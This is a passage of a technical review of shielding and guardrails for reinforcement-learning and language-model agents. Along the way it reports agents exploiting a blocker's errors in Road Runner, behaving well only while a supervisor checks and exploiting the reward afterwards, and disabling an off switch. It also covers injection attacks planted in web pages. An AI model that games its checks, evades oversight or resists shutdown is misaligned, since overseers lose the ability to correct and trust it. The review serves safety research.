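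The most cautious estimator was not always the safest. In the aircraft task, a robust shield tended to keep the agent on the first reasonably safe route it found. The agent had the most data about that route, so the intervals there were narrow and the worst case looked mild. A safer route could look worse because the agent had rarely tried it. An optimistic shield let the agent explore such routes. PAC intervals sometimes stayed too wide to be useful, and in the antlion task, agents with MAP hardly left the area around the starting point.

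More frequent updates did not always help. Updating every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000 raised the share of unsafe episodes from 8% to 13% in the aircraft task and from about 4% to 10% in the antlion task. In the gravity task, it lowered the share from 4% to zero, but the average reward became negative.

Brorholt and colleagues report that updating the model and shield takes more computation than any other part of their method, but they give no running times. Other studies suggest that computing time varies widely. For Jansen and colleagues' largest Pac-Man maze, computing the shield took about five and a half hours on a single processor core. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, needed less than a second to calculate the risks for models with up to 87,000 states. After that, their shields could check between 700 and 3,000 decisions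 per second.

### Small permitted risks can add up

Requiring each action to have at least a 95% chance of survival does not keep the total risk below 5%, even if the model is perfect. The calculation at each step ignores the risks already taken and assumes that the agent will make the safest possible choices after the current action. Suppose an agent makes 20 decisions, each between a completely safe action and one with a 4% chance of immediate failure. The shield allows the risky action every time, because the agent could choose the safe action from then on. An agent that always takes the risky action has a 56% chance of failing (1 − 0.96²⁰).

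Heck and colleagues measured this effect with a similar shield that also checks each decision separately. In a power management task, they set the limit on total risk at 1%. The shield allowed every action of an agent that ignored safety, and the agent failed 48% of the time.

They also prove that no shield can completely solve the problem. Suppose a coin flip sends an agent into one of two rooms. Each room has a safe action and a fatal one, and the limit on total risk is 50%. An agent that would take the fatal action in only one of the rooms stays within the limit, but an agent that would take it in both always dies. A shield in the left room cannot observe what the agent would have done in the right room, so it must either block some agents that are safe enough or allow some that are not.

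A shield can still keep every agent within the limit if it blocks some acceptable behavior. Heck and colleagues' shields track the agent's past choices and permit more risky actions only when the total risk stays within the limit. In a drone delivery task with a 20% limit, an agent that ignored safety crashed 24% of the time under the earlier kind of shield, which blocked nothing. Under a new shield that learned from the agent's proposals during operation, the agent crashed 16% of the time and could take 54% of its chosen actions. A shield that allowed only the safest actions would have permitted 21%.

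These shields require the true probabilities. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses intervals instead and gives the agent a risk budget. At each step, the expected budget for the next state must not exceed the current budget, even under the worst probabilities within the intervals. In the earlier example, an agent with a budget of 0.1 could choose A (risk 0.28) up to about 22% of the time and B (risk 0.05) otherwise, because 0.22 × 0.28 + 0.78 × 0.05 is about 0.1.

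Hamel-De le Court and colleagues learn the intervals before training, using a simulator that can try every action in every state. They collect between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state-action pair. With 1,000 states and four actions, 20,000 samples per pair would take 80 million simulated steps, including many deliberate attempts at dangerous actions. With too few samples, the intervals are sometimes so wide that no shield can meet the safety limit. With somewhat more, the agent is safe but earns little reward. Shields based on single estimates instead of intervals often earned more reward but frequently failed to meet the safety limit when data were limited. The tests measured safety over only 15 episodes per evaluation and used three random seeds, so the proof is stronger evidence for the method's safety than the tests.

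### Choosing the best of the safe actions

A shield that blocks an action must also supply a replacement. Stopping is often safe, but it may leave the agent stuck. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) uses simulated steps to find a safe action that also makes progress. Dyna-Q is a form of Q-learning in which the agent learns from both real steps and steps simulated in a model of its environment.

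Before each move, the shield checks whether the agent's usual policy would stay safe for the next few steps. If so, the agent follows it. Otherwise, the program:

1. copies the Q-values of all the states the agent could soon reach
2. simulates steps from those states, replacing any unsafe action with one from a fallback controller
3. updates the copied Q-values with the results, so that they reflect what the agent can achieve when only safe actions are available
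4. usually picks the action with the highest updated value, with occasional random choices to avoid endless loops.

A final check replaces the action if it is still unsafe. Simulation errors can therefore slow the agent but can't cause it to take an unsafe action.

Jin and colleagues trained an agent on a small grid, then blocked its usual path. Without a shield, the agent hit the new obstacle. A shield that replaced unsafe moves with stopping kept it safe, but it never reached the goal. When the predictive shield looked one step further ahead, the agent got around the obstacle. Its routes were on average 6% longer than the shortest possible, and each move took 1.15 seconds to compute. Looking two steps further ahead reduced the extra distance to 5% but took 1.76 seconds per move.

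In another grid, a gate on the usual path stayed closed until the third step. The predictive shield started the agent on a detour, then sent it back through the gate once it opened. The agent reached the goal four steps sooner than an agent retrained with the gate closed. Waiting at the gate was slightly better, but would have been a poor choice if the gate had stayed closed longer.

This shield protects the agent only after training. During training, the agent took random actions half the time and learned about collisions by colliding. Moving obstacles would also be a problem. Jin and colleagues calculate that an obstacle that moves one cell at a time could be in any of 25 cells by the third predicted step, more than half the cells in their grids.

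### Rating a whole course of action

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) assesses sequences of actions, called options, instead of single steps. An option is a ready-made course of action, such as driving to the next intersection to the north. Once the agent chooses an option, it follows it to the end.

Hand-written rules give the probability that each small step is safe, based on what the agent's sensors detect in the four neighboring cells. The safety of an option is the product of these probabilities, averaged over the ways the option could unfold. An option with ten steps that are each 99% safe is about 90% safe overall.

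The method has no model of the environment. Instead, a safety critic learns each option's safety from experience, with a target of:

p × [ b + (1 − b) × estimate for the next state ]

Here p is the safety of the current step, and b is the probability that the option ends after that step. The program uses p alone if the option ends, and multiplies p by the estimated safety of the remaining steps if it continues.

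The shield multiplies the policy's probability of choosing each option by that option's safety, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the policy favors north over west by 80% to 20%, but north is only 10% safe and west is completely safe, the chance of going north falls to 29%. The agent can still make the dangerous choice, and if all its options are equally dangerous, the probabilities stay the same.

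Ascari and colleagues tested option shielding in LogiCity, a simulated city where pedestrians block the shortest route at school time. On one map, the agent had a 30% chance of repeating its previous movement instead of making the new one, so it could slide into a pedestrian. Compared with a shield that checked only the next step, option shielding reduced training violations by 75% when the critic learned alongside the policy, and by 98% when the critic had learned beforehand. They do not report how many violations happened during that earlier learning.

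On a larger map, the agent with the one-step shield never learned to reach the goal. The option agents had a big advantage because they made far fewer decisions. In a fairer comparison, with unshielded agents that used the same options, option shielding reduced violations by 87% even when the critic started untrained. It also increased training time from 115 to 156 seconds per 100,000 steps on a laptop.

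### Hard and statistical guarantees

A hard guarantee rules out every violation as long as its assumptions are true, while a statistical guarantee allows for some chance that the model is wrong and may also permit a set level of risk even when the model is right.

| Method | What it guarantees | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | No violations while the shield is on (hard) | A safe start, a safe fallback controller and a complete list of each action's possible results |
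| Heck and colleagues, strictest shields | Total risk stays within the limit | The exact transition probabilities |
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | With 95% confidence, total risk stays within the limit (statistical) | Enough samples of every action in every state, and either a list of possible transitions or a minimum probability for each |
| Brorholt and colleagues, PAC | With 90% confidence, the intervals contain the true probabilities (statistical), but total risk has no limit | A correct list of possible transitions |
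| Brorholt and colleagues, LUI or MAP | Estimates become correct with unlimited data | Unlimited visits to every transition |
| Ascari and colleagues | No limit on violations | Suitable options, correct rules and error-free sensors, for the estimates to be meaningful |

The 90% confidence of the PAC guarantee applies to one model at a time. If a program recalculates the model ten times, with a 10% chance of error each time, the chance that at least one model is wrong could reach 100% in the worst case. Designers can correct for this by allowing each model a 1% chance of error. With 1,000 uncertain transitions, this would widen the intervals by only about 11%.

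## Human intervention and what an agent learns when its action is replaced

The shields in the previous section need at least a list of the possible results of each action. When nobody can write such a list, a person can watch the agent and stop it. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested this on three Atari games with a method called Human Intervention Reinforcement Learning (HIRL). A person vetoes dangerous moves for a few hours, then a neural network trained to imitate the vetoes takes over.

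When a human veto or any other shield replaces an agent's action, the learning algorithm has to credit the result to either the action the agent chose or the one the environment received. Which action it credits affects whether the agent learns to avoid the danger or only learns to behave well while the shield is on.

### From human vetoes to an automatic blocker

At each step, the agent proposes an action. If the human overseer considers it catastrophic, they send a safe action to the game instead, and the agent gets a penalty in place of the game's reward. A catastrophe is whatever the overseer finds unacceptable even at the start of training, so nobody has to define it in advance.

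Two of the researchers slowed the games down and watched every frame for 4.5 hours, while the program recorded each state, the proposed action, and whether they blocked it. An image-recognition network, the Blocker, then learned to predict which actions they would block. It blocks any action it scores above a threshold. Saunders and colleagues set the threshold low enough that the Blocker would stop some harmless moves rather than miss a catastrophe. The game then ran at full speed for 12 to 24 hours with the Blocker always on.

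The Blocker also needs a safe action to replace the blocked one. In Pong, it always moved the paddle up. In Space Invaders, it kept the agent's movement but cancelled the shot. In Road Runner, the agent took the penalty and had to choose again. The Blocker never vetoed the action it rated least dangerous, so at least one action was always available.

Saunders and colleagues chose only catastrophes that a last-moment correction can prevent. Losing a point in Pong would not qualify, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier, and an overseer would need to be good at the game to recognise it. HIRL therefore has the same weakness as the single-decision queries in Introspection Learning.

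### Results in three games

In Pong, the paddle had to stay away from the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent was not allowed to shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it was not allowed to lose a life on the first level. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

With HIRL, the agents had no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. In Road Runner, deaths fell from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000. At the lower rate, the agent would still die 1,600 times in 16 million frames.

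The agents without oversight are a weak comparison, at least in Pong, where the ordinary rules give no reason to avoid the bottom of the screen. Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that went through the same human phase and were then penalized for catastrophes but not blocked from causing them. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything an agent could earn in an episode, so causing a catastrophe could never increase its total reward. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than those without oversight, but they never stopped causing them, and they earned less reward than the HIRL agents. In Space Invaders, the learning algorithm clipped every reward to +1 or −1, so the penalty could not outweigh the game's other rewards. Some catastrophes there may have gained the agent more reward than the penalty took away.

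### Why the penalised agents kept failing in Pong

An agent might repeat a move that has lost it so much reward for either of two likely reasons. The Pong agent used A3C, an algorithm that draws each action at random from the policy's probabilities, so even a good policy occasionally produces a move to which it assigns a very low probability. The other possible cause is catastrophic forgetting, since A3C learns only from recent experience.

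Saunders and colleagues separated the two explanations by counting how often the HIRL agent still attempted a catastrophe after it had mastered Pong. They ran it with and without random actions, and with learning on and off.

| Catastrophes attempted per episode | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Agent draws actions at random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Agent always takes the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

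Taking the most probable action every time increased the attempts more than sixfold in the agent that was still learning, whereas it would have reduced them if random choice were the main cause. Switching off learning reduced them in both cases. The policy's probability of making a catastrophic move also kept changing after the agent had mastered the game, ranging from one in a billion to 0.3. These results are strong evidence of forgetting in Pong, the only game tested.

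The Blocker has to stay on because the agent's network keeps changing during training, so an agent that has stopped attempting catastrophes can start again.

### An agent that finds the Blocker's mistakes

In Pong, the same Blocker worked for agents with other network designs and another learning algorithm. It even stopped every attempt to enter the forbidden zone by an agent that had previously been rewarded for doing so.

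Road Runner was harder because the agent could earn more points from the Blocker's errors. If Road Runner dies at the right moment, the game repeats part of the first level, where an unskilled player earns more points than on the second. With an early version of the Blocker, deaths were rare for about 16 million frames. The agent then learned to go to the top right corner of the screen and wait for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker failed to stop this, probably because it had seen few similar images. The death rate climbed almost to the level of an agent with no oversight.

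The agent could exploit the Blocker's mistakes without knowing that a Blocker existed. It tried many things at random, and reinforcement learning strengthened whatever earned points, including any death that the Blocker missed. A classifier can therefore do well on recorded data and fail later, because training pushes the agent towards the cases that the classifier gets wrong.

Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames. Retraining the network on the corrected labels reduced the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

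### The cost in human hours

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's working time as:

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, a person took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and training the Blocker took 120 examples of catastrophes, which comes to about 4.4 hours of human time. The total was low because the new agent attempted catastrophes often. Once it had learned to avoid them, after 200,000 frames, only about one observation in 100,000 was a catastrophe. Had the rate been that low from the start, collecting the 120 examples would have taken 110 days.

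A safer agent therefore makes its overseer's job longer, and so do dangers that the agent reaches late. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player can fall off ledges in many rooms, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge. Saunders and colleagues estimate that a person would have to oversee it for a year or more. At 0.1 seconds per frame, about the fastest a person could manage, reviewing those frames would take 2,800 hours, or roughly a year of eight-hour days.

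Vetoes can also stop the agent from giving the overseer the examples needed to train the Blocker. In Space Invaders, the agent starts on the left. After a few penalties for shooting the left barrier, the agent stayed to the left of that barrier and rarely went near the other two. Recording enough shots at those two would have taken an estimated 70 hours, so the researchers started some episodes in the middle or on the right.

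One suggestion is to use agents that look for catastrophes early on, while a person is watching. Another is to call the person only when the agent is near danger or somewhere new, which works only if the program that makes the call never misses a new kind of danger. ReQueST avoids constant watching by asking people to judge imagined behavior, but it needs a good world model.

### Crediting the chosen or the executed action

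In the earlier Cliff Walk example, an agent on an edge square valued moving up at −1.4, left at −1.2, right at −1.1 and the untried move down at 0. Suppose it chooses down, and a shield sends it up instead. It loses 1 point for the step, and the best value in its new square is −1. Without discounting, the learning target is −2. The learning rate is 0.5.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey of methods with formal safety guarantees, lists four ways to record such a step. With a penalty of 100 for proposing an unsafe action, they give these results:

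| What the algorithm updates | Value of down | Value of up | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed action | 0 | −1.7 | Down |
| Chosen action, no penalty | −1 | −1.4 | Down |
| Chosen action, with penalty | −51 | −1.4 | Right |
| Both, with penalty for the chosen action | −51 | −1.7 | Right |

If the executed action gets the credit, the agent receives correct information about moving up but none about moving down. It will choose down on every visit, and it will fall if someone removes the shield.

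Crediting the chosen action without a penalty makes the agent avoid down only because down leads to a detour. After a second blocked attempt, down is worth −1.5 and the agent prefers to move right. If the shield had sent it right, towards the goal, choosing down would end up with the same value as choosing right, and the agent would have no reason to prefer either, even though down is a fall without the shield.

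If the agent is penalized when a person blocks its action, it learns to avoid that action. HIRL works this way. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes a forerunner of HIRL that also uses a penalty but sends no replacement action. In that method, an agent that tries to step into lava stays where it is and receives a penalty at least as large as the one for entering the lava. The agent isn't told that a person intervened, so it experiences the lava square as a wall that gives a penalty when hit.

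Whether an agent should learn from the proposed action or the executed one also depends on the learning algorithm. On-policy algorithms such as PPO need data from the current policy, and the executed action did not come from it. Off-policy algorithms can learn from either action. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that the critic learn from the executed action, not only from the unsafe one the agent proposed. This gives the critic accurate information, but it isn't always best for the policy. Agents trained with Recovery RL rarely completed their tasks unless the algorithm credited the proposed action with the outcome.

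A shield can hide unsafe actions so that the agent chooses only from the permitted ones. The agent's choice then never has to be replaced, but the agent learns nothing about the hidden actions.

### Which algorithms ignore the replacement?

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies the same problem in general form. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the environment carries out whatever action the agent draws from its policy π. The paper adds a function, P(a | π, s), for the probability that action a is carried out in state s when the agent has policy π. This function can represent a shield, a human veto, a faulty motor or random exploration. Because it can depend on the whole policy, it can also represent a supervisor who inspects what the agent would do in other states.

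They compared four algorithms. The first three credit the executed action but estimate the value of the next state differently:

- Q-learning uses the highest value of any action there, even one that a shield would block.
- Virtual Sarsa uses the value of an action drawn from the agent's own policy, before any replacement.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the value of the action that actually happens there, after any replacement.
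- Evolution strategies skip these estimates. They try out whole policies and favor those that earn the most.

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa learn values as if the agent's actions were always carried out, so the agent gains nothing by avoiding its supervisor. With Empirical Sarsa, a future intervention lowers the value of the state where it would happen, so the agent learns to avoid those states. But it still picks its current action as if nobody would replace it. Evolution strategies can exploit anything that raises the total reward, including ways to avoid triggering an immediate intervention.

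Langlois and Everitt demonstrated this with a small task. An agent chooses between a simulation and the real world. In either, it can do its job honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest work earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in the real world, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 and 3. If the agent chooses the real world, a supervisor first checks whether its policy would exploit the flaw in the simulation. If so, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points. The agent has a 10% chance of being sent to the environment it did not choose. The average rewards below follow from these rules.

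| Algorithm | Where the agent goes | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Works honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |

A fully honest agent that chose reality would earn a reward of 1.8. Each algorithm produced the same policy in all 100 training runs. Evolution strategies found the highest-reward policy, which behaves well during the check and badly afterwards. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are preferable here despite their low rewards, because the supervisor can see that something is wrong.

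Ignoring interventions isn't always good. In two gridworlds from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, agents trained with Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left their off switch alone but drank whisky that made their later actions random. Agents trained with the other two algorithms avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch. In some cases, designers can choose between these outcomes. If they record the action the agent chose instead of the one it carried out, Q-learning treats the randomness as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky.

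The proof that Q-learning converges requires the agent to repeatedly take every action in every state, and a strict shield breaks this condition. The agent never takes a blocked action, so it has no data on it, which is why moving down keeps its value of 0 in the Cliff Walk example. With Q-learning, the agent does not learn to work around the shield, or why the shield blocks certain actions.

### Agents that need their shield

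The experiments in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* show why it is risky to discard a shield once the agent has learned an optimal policy, which *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) says designers may do. The agents played a two-player version of Snake, in which each snake has to eat its own apples without colliding. The shield blocked moves that were too likely to end in a collision. Some agents also lost 100 points for every action the shield blocked, whether or not they had proposed it.

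After 270,000 training steps, the researchers had each agent play 1,000 games with the shield and 1,000 without. These are the results for agents whose rewards encouraged risky attacks on the other snake:

| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield, no penalties | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield with penalties | 741 | 925 |

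During training, every shielded agent did better than the unshielded one. After training, all four agents performed about equally well with the shield on. With the shield off, the agent trained without one, which had learned by crashing, won most often. Penalties for blocked actions helped, but the penalised agents still lost more games than the agent trained without a shield.

The researchers suggest that the penalties were less informative than real collisions because the agent received them for moves that might lead to a collision several steps later. The fixed size of the penalty may also matter. Under the strict shield, a move with a 2% chance of a collision gets the same −100 as a certain crash, whereas in ordinary experience the agent would lose about 2 points on average for that move. Shielded agents have also had little practice in the difficult situations that an unshielded agent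 gets into after a mistake.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, found an even stronger dependence with a simulated drone, and a way to reduce it. The drone had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds, within limits on its position, speed and angle. Their shield, which roboticists usually call a safety filter, used a model of the drone to plan 20 steps ahead and changed each unsafe command as little as possible. For each change, the agent lost reward equal to α times the square of the change's size. The highest possible return was 250.

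| Training | Return with shield | Return without shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| Shield, α = 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Shield, α = 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Shield, α = 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Shield, α = 100 | 202 | 202 |

The agent with α = 1 had the best return under the shield but could hardly fly without it. With α = 10, the agent's return under the shield was almost as high, and it did equally well without the shield on average, though those results varied a lot.

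The size of the rewards helps explain the difference. The drone earns at most 1 point per step. For a correction with a squared size of 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 points when α is 1, so the agent can still earn up to 0.9 points on that step. When α is 10, the penalty is a full point, so the agent has to learn to fly without the help.

However, a good return does not guarantee safety. With the shield off, all the agents broke the limits, though less often at higher values of α. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues added a shield to the agents that had trained without one, their return fell. This was because the position limits cut off the outer edge of the figure of eight, and these agents had learned to fly without regard to them.

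### When a shield speeds up learning

In the same drone experiments, the shielded agents with α = 1 reached a return of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps than agents trained without a shield or penalties. They broke the limits in 0.22% of training steps, compared with 82.8% for those agents. Shielded agents needed at best 1.8 times fewer steps than unshielded agents that were penalised for breaking the limits.

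Action replacement was only one reason the shielded agents learned in 2.5 times fewer steps. They also started every episode from a state that the shield could certify as safe, and this alone made learning much faster. The shield also contained an accurate model of the drone, which the other agents lacked. Each training step took about five times as long to compute, so training took roughly twice as much computing time overall. In a slower, more detailed simulator, the shield made each step only about 14% longer. The number of steps matters more than computing time on a real robot, where each trial takes time and can cause damage.

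*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect shield does not lower the best return a safe agent can achieve. A perfect shield changes an action only if that action could lead to a state from which the agent can no longer be sure of avoiding failure. The best safe policy never proposes such an action, so it runs unchanged and earns its full return. No other policy can do better under the shield, because the shield makes its behavior safe too. If the shield never changes, the agent also learns in an ordinary, stable environment, so the usual convergence proofs still hold. The adaptive shields in the previous section don't meet this condition, since they change as the model improves.

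Oh and colleagues tested two imperfect shields on a simulated car. One used a learned network to estimate whether a state was safe. The other simulated each proposed move, followed by a fallback policy, and allowed the move only if the car could reach a safe stop. Agents with the simulating shield had no violations in two tasks with five random seeds each. Agents with the learned network had some violations, but fewer than agents trained without a shield. These counts exclude any violations while the shields were being trained.

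Agents with the simulating shield learned much faster than the others in the task where the car earned more reward by driving fast around a circle close to a wall. The gain was smaller in the task where the car had to reach a goal among four pillars. Oh and colleagues suggest that the shortest path to the goal was often safe anyway, so the shield had fewer useless attempts to prevent.

Other studies fit this explanation. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents were tested in gridworlds with slippery ground near lava. Shielded agents earned high rewards early, while unshielded agents reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava. When the danger was an opponent trying to catch the agent, the unshielded agent never learned to escape, and its reward stayed low. Abel and colleagues made a simulated taxi driver learn faster by blocking it from dropping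 passengers in the wrong place, which removed a large part of the task that was not worth exploring.

A shield can also slow learning or lower the final reward by blocking the best action. Abel and colleagues show how to prevent this when the supervisor's estimate of each action's value is wrong by at most β. The shield should block an action only if its estimated value is more than 2β below the highest estimate. Suppose β is 1 and the estimates for three actions are 10, 8 and 7. The shield blocks the third, whose true value is at most 8, because the first is worth at least 9. It has to allow the second because the first two could both be worth 9. But their true values could also be 11 and 7, so a permitted action can be up to 4β worse than the best one.

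### What decides whether the shield can come off

If the shield stays on after training, the agent's dependence on it does little harm. The Snake agents and the drones both did well under the shields they had trained with, and the proof by Oh and colleagues assumes that the agent keeps the same shield. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), on robots trained to compete with each other, calls keeping the shield critical, because during training the robots learn tactics that avoid unnecessary corrections. The remaining risk is the shield's own errors, one of which the agent in Road Runner found and exploited. *FAITH* (2026), which trains a shield for systems with many dimensions, proves an equivalence for perfect shields but warns that the proof gives no guarantee for the learned one.

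If the agent must eventually run without the shield, it has to learn that the blocked actions are bad, not just that they have no effect. Large enough penalties can teach this, and the results for the drone and Snake suggest that it also helps if the penalties reflect how dangerous each action is. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) combined a shield during training with a reward for safe actions. The humanoid robot then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs in the real world without a shield.

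Shrinking corrections during training can be an early sign that the agent is learning to act safely without the shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) describes a drifting car whose shield made large corrections at first and smaller ones as the agent learned to steer. But a shield that rarely acts may still be preventing a few serious mistakes, so designers also need to test the policy with the shield off, in a simulator or another setting where failures are harmless.

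Such a test is valid only for the network as it was when tested. The Pong agent had received penalties for every blocked move and had mastered the game, but it still attempted a catastrophe about once every 80 episodes while it kept learning. The attempts stopped only when Saunders and colleagues switched off both learning and random choice of actions. An agent that must work without a shield should therefore stop learning before the final test, and the shield should be restored if training resumes.

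## Forecasting consequences in language-model and robot agents

Language models, which are neural networks trained to continue text, can now operate computers. A program gives the model a description of the screen, the model proposes a click or a command, and the program carries it out. Such an agent can delete files and send emails, so trial and error is risky. It is also impractical because real software doesn't let an agent try one action, go back and try another, as *Computer-Using World Model* (2026) points out.

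An agent can query itself about the outcome of a proposed action instead of trying it. Before the program carries out the action, a model forecasts the outcome in words or as a risk score, and the agent takes the action, revises it or drops it. *R-WoM* (2025) uses forecasts to improve performance. A world model simulates a few steps after each of several proposed actions, and the agent takes the action with the best predicted result. However, *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) reports that forecasts add little when the agents already have tutorials.

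Safety methods use the forecast to decide whether a step goes ahead. Researchers usually call the component that does this a guardrail, but it is a kind of shield. Most of these methods protect an already trained agent, so the forecast changes what the agent does next but not its policy.

### SafePred: forecasts in words

*SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) focuses mainly on harm that appears after a delay. In one example, an agent setting up a project changes the operating system's version of Python. The project then runs, so the step looks successful. But other programs needed the old version, and repairing the damage may mean reinstalling the system.

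Chen and colleagues' method, SafePred, uses a language model as the world model. For each proposed step, this model receives the task, the screen as text, the agent's plan, up to seven earlier steps and a list of safety rules. It then writes a short-term forecast of what will change on the screen, and a long-term forecast of whether the step helps or blocks the task and whether anyone could undo it. SafePred doesn't simulate the steps in between, because Chen and colleagues consider long simulations unreliable when the screen can change or an attacker can interfere at any point.

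The model next lists the rules that the predicted outcome would break, and a fixed formula turns the list into a risk score. If the score is at or below a threshold, the agent takes the step. Otherwise the model outputs an explanation of the problem and an alternative, and the agent revises its plan and tries again, up to a set number of times. In one test, an agent was about to enter a made-up password to run a script with administrator rights. The model predicted that the password could end up in logs or shared code, and the agent waited for the user to type the real one.

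Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the world model. They used 100 desktop tasks from OS-Harm, along with WASP, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in web pages. HarmonyGuard is an earlier shield that checks each step against the rules without forecasting.

| | No shield | HarmonyGuard | SafePred |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Harm: tasks without a violation | 87% | 93% | 99% |
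| OS-Harm: tasks completed | 22% | 24% | 35% |
| WASP: tasks without a violation | 54.8% | 92.9% | 97.6% |
| WASP: tasks completed | 63.1% | 76.2% | 97.6% |

The agent also completed more tasks, possibly because one of the rules forbids steps that don't serve the task. SafePred could therefore stop the agent from repeatedly clicking the same useless button. On OS-Harm, SafePred increased the amount of text processed per task by 86% and roughly tripled the average running time, about the same slowdown as with HarmonyGuard.

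The evidence on delayed harm is thinner. Chen and colleagues classified 44 of the OS-Harm tasks as having long-term risks. The agent already followed the rules in 41 of them without a shield, and SafePred raised this to 44. So only 3 of the 12 additional safe tasks involved the long-term risks that SafePred was designed for. Chen and colleagues report a 35% success rate on the 44 tasks, but no whole number of successes out of 44 gives 35%. Their other totals imply 11 successes (25%), one more than without a shield. They acknowledge that current benchmarks mostly test immediate violations.

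### DreamGuard: forecasts as risk scores

Writing out a forecast in words takes several seconds per step. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the text with a list of numbers. A language model converts the task, observations and actions into numbers, and a small network keeps a running summary of everything so far. When the agent proposes an action, the network predicts the next summary and calculates two scores from that prediction.

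The first score estimates whether this action would do harm, and the second estimates whether the agent is heading towards harm. For example, an agent might find an internal file, move it to a shared folder and then create a public link to it. Only the last step leaks the file, but the earlier ones make the leak possible.

To train the second score, Lin and colleagues give the harmful step a label of 1 and earlier steps labels that decrease with distance from it. A step d steps before the harm gets the label exp(−(d − 1)/ρ), up to a maximum distance. If ρ is 3, the three steps before the harm get labels of 0.51, 0.72 and 1, in order. The fear model of Lipton and colleagues instead gives every state within its radius the same label.

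DreamGuard averages the second score over recent steps in two ways, then combines both averages with the first score:

combined risk = 1 − (1 − w₁p₁)(1 − w₂p₂)(1 − w₃p₃)

Each p is one of the three values, and each w is its weight. Weighted values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 give a combined risk of 0.79, so several moderate values can produce a high combined risk. DreamGuard blocks the action if the first score is above one threshold and pauses the agent if the combined risk is above another.

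The thresholds come from runs known to be safe. For the second threshold, the program records the highest combined risk in each safe run. With 99 safe runs and an accepted false-alarm rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th lowest of these values. About 10% of new safe runs would then cause a false alarm, if they resemble the old ones.

DreamGuard was trained on one benchmark, SafetyDrift. In tests on the same benchmark, it caught 96.3% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms in 3.7% of safe ones. These percentages are consistent with a test of only 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs. DreamGuard intervened an average of 3.6 steps before the first harmful action. On three other benchmarks, it caught 74% to 77% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms in 10% to 29% of safe ones. Each check took about 25 milliseconds.

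Lin and colleagues also tested SafePred on the four benchmarks. It caught only 15% to 38% of unsafe runs and took 7 to 19 seconds per check. The earlier results measured how an agent behaved after it had a chance to revise its steps, so the new results don't directly contradict them. But the new results suggest that SafePred's success depends heavily on the setting. Chen and colleagues warn that its forecasts are limited by the quality of the safety rules and the model's reasoning.

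When DreamGuard's network scored the current situation instead of the predicted one, it caught about the same share of unsafe runs on one benchmark, but false alarms rose from 9.8% to 25.4%. In a live test with GPT-5.1 as the agent, DreamGuard achieved a safety rate of 73% and preserved 90% of the agent's usefulness. However, it can only stop an action, not suggest a safer one.

### Do forecasts make language-model agents safer?

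In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask whether agents become safer when forecasts have more influence on their decisions, whether the forecasts are accurate, and whether the agents' decisions depend on the forecasts' content.

For the first question, they tested four language models on digital workflows from a benchmark called HarnessAudit and on simulated household tasks from IS-Bench. Each model worked under three conditions. It had no forecasts, or it could request a forecast and was free to ignore it, or a shield like SafePred's checked its steps and blocked those with too high a predicted risk. The same language model usually acted as both agent and forecaster. These are the workflow results, with scores from 0 to 100:

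| Agent | Safety: no forecasts | Safety: optional | Safety: mandatory | Completion: no forecasts | Completion: optional | Completion: mandatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
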